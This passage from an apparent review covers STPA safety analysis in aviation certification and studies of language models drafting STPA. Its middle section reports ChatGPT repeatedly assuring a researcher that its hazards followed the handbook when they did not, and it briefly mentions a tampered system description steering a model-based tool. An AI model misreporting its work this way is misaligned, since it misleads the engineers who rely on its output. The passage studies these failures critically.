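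One participant in the five-agency evaluation suggested a similar division of effort. Aviation grades the rigour of software development from level A, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, to level E. The participant thought a system built mostly to level C, with level A monitors and a thorough STPA by specialists from several fields, might be safer than one built to level A throughout. Nobody has tested that suggestion, and it does not settle which level a neural network could meet.

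### STPA in aviation standards

Aircraft developers commonly follow guidelines published by SAE International, an engineering association. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) explains that one of these guidelines, ARP4754A (the edition then in use), is not legally binding. European law binds applicants only to the EU's regulations and implementing rules. EASA's certification specifications and its accepted ways of meeting them are not binding, and the SAE guideline is only advice on how to satisfy EASA. An applicant may therefore propose another method, but must convince the regulator that it is as good. Stoll applied STPA to the solar aircraft and proposed adding it to later editions of the guideline.

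In 2017 the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer reported that it had proposed STPA as an alternative way to comply with an aviation security standard, and that the proposal was accepted. The helicopter maker Bell used STPA alongside the SAE safety process on an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. Bell's engineers planned to copy the new STPA findings into the standard tables, but some of the unsafe behaviour did not fit because FHA has no place for causes of that kind.

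The FAA was not ready to judge an application based on STPA when Thomas and Van Houdt wrote. It had no guidance for applicants and no sufficiently specific criteria for its reviewers, and its staff had too little practical experience. Participants also pointed out that companies have an incentive not to use STPA, because finding new dangers may only lengthen their certification, while a competitor that never looks for them faces fewer questions. They recommended pilot programmes on real applications, and some wanted regulators to require STPA.

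SAE's own STPA standard, J3307, does not settle these questions. It lets auditors check that a team has carried out the method properly, but an applicant needs to know which certification requirements the results will satisfy.

### Drafting STPA with language models

Because STPA is slow and repetitive, many engineers have tried using language models for it. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave the STPA handbook to the then-current version of ChatGPT and asked for the losses and hazards of a communications satellite. ChatGPT listed faulty components, such as a malfunctioning thermal control system, although the handbook says that hazards must describe the state of the whole system. After two hours and 22 rounds of correction, it had produced two acceptable hazards. After about half an hour of learning, a person new to STPA typically completes the same task in 10 to 20 minutes,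 with no more than three rounds of review.

ChatGPT changed only the words that Thomas pointed out, and assured him each time that the result followed the handbook. Thomas then treated the person reviewing the model's output as a controller and looked for unsafe control actions. One was that the reviewer accepts hazards that are wrong. This could happen if results arrive too fast to check properly, so the reviewer looks for the mistakes people usually make and misses the different ones the model has made.

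This was a single trial with simple prompts, and models have improved greatly since. Later studies from the same period still found substantial errors. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA unaided, and concluded that neither used systems thinking or followed up its own earlier answers. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half the UCAs that ChatGPT-4 wrote. *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, by Martins, da Silva and colleagues, reports that this study analysed a search-and-rescue drone and found the model more useful for writing loss scenarios and spotting duplicates.

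Martins and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read a description of an aircraft system and write its losses, hazards and constraints. About 80% of what it wrote matched the reference analyses, and its output included 81% of the items in them, so an engineer would have to remove about one item in five and find almost as many that were missing. The reference analyses are also a doubtful standard, because other language models wrote 99 of the 134 documents and their analyses. For those documents, the scores measure agreement between models rather than with experts.

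Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report high accuracy on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built. Their open-source software also uses language models to maintain the links between hazards, UCAs and requirements. Broken links were among the most common faults in the warehouse robot's tables, and a computer can check for them as often as needed.

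*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool designed to stop a model from skipping rows. Ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and UCA type, and the model must fill each slot with a UCA or explain why none applies. In tests with models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 UCAs per system. But a model also lists the controllers and commands, without any such safeguard, so a controller it omits never gets a slot.

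The team also ran STPA on the tool itself and found dangers such as a tampered system description steering the analysis, or a report going out with known errors. They gave the model 21 rules, including not to invent safety standards or write constraints too vague to test. With these rules, the average safety score on 20 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour rose from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. None of the four main findings measures how many of the tool's UCAs an expert would accept.

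The order of work may matter as much as the AI model. Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI draft spend most of their effort checking its contents and too little looking for omissions. They also tend to doubt any danger that the model did not mention, and managers may cut their time because the draft arrived so quickly. Siddique treats these effects as factors to be multiplied. If four of them each left a reviewer with 80% of their ability to find dangers, together they would leave 0.8⁴, or 41%. The paper says the combined loss is far greater than the sum of the separate losses, but multiplication gives a loss of 59%, less than the 80% from adding them. For the paper's claim to hold, the effects would have to make each other worse, as Siddique says time pressure does.

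These estimates are theoretical, and Siddique has not tested them on safety engineers. The closest evidence in the paper is a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities. Siddique proposes a remedy that is easy to try, in which engineers complete their own analysis first and then ask the model what they have missed. For STPA, they would draw the control structure themselves and let the software generate the slots from it.
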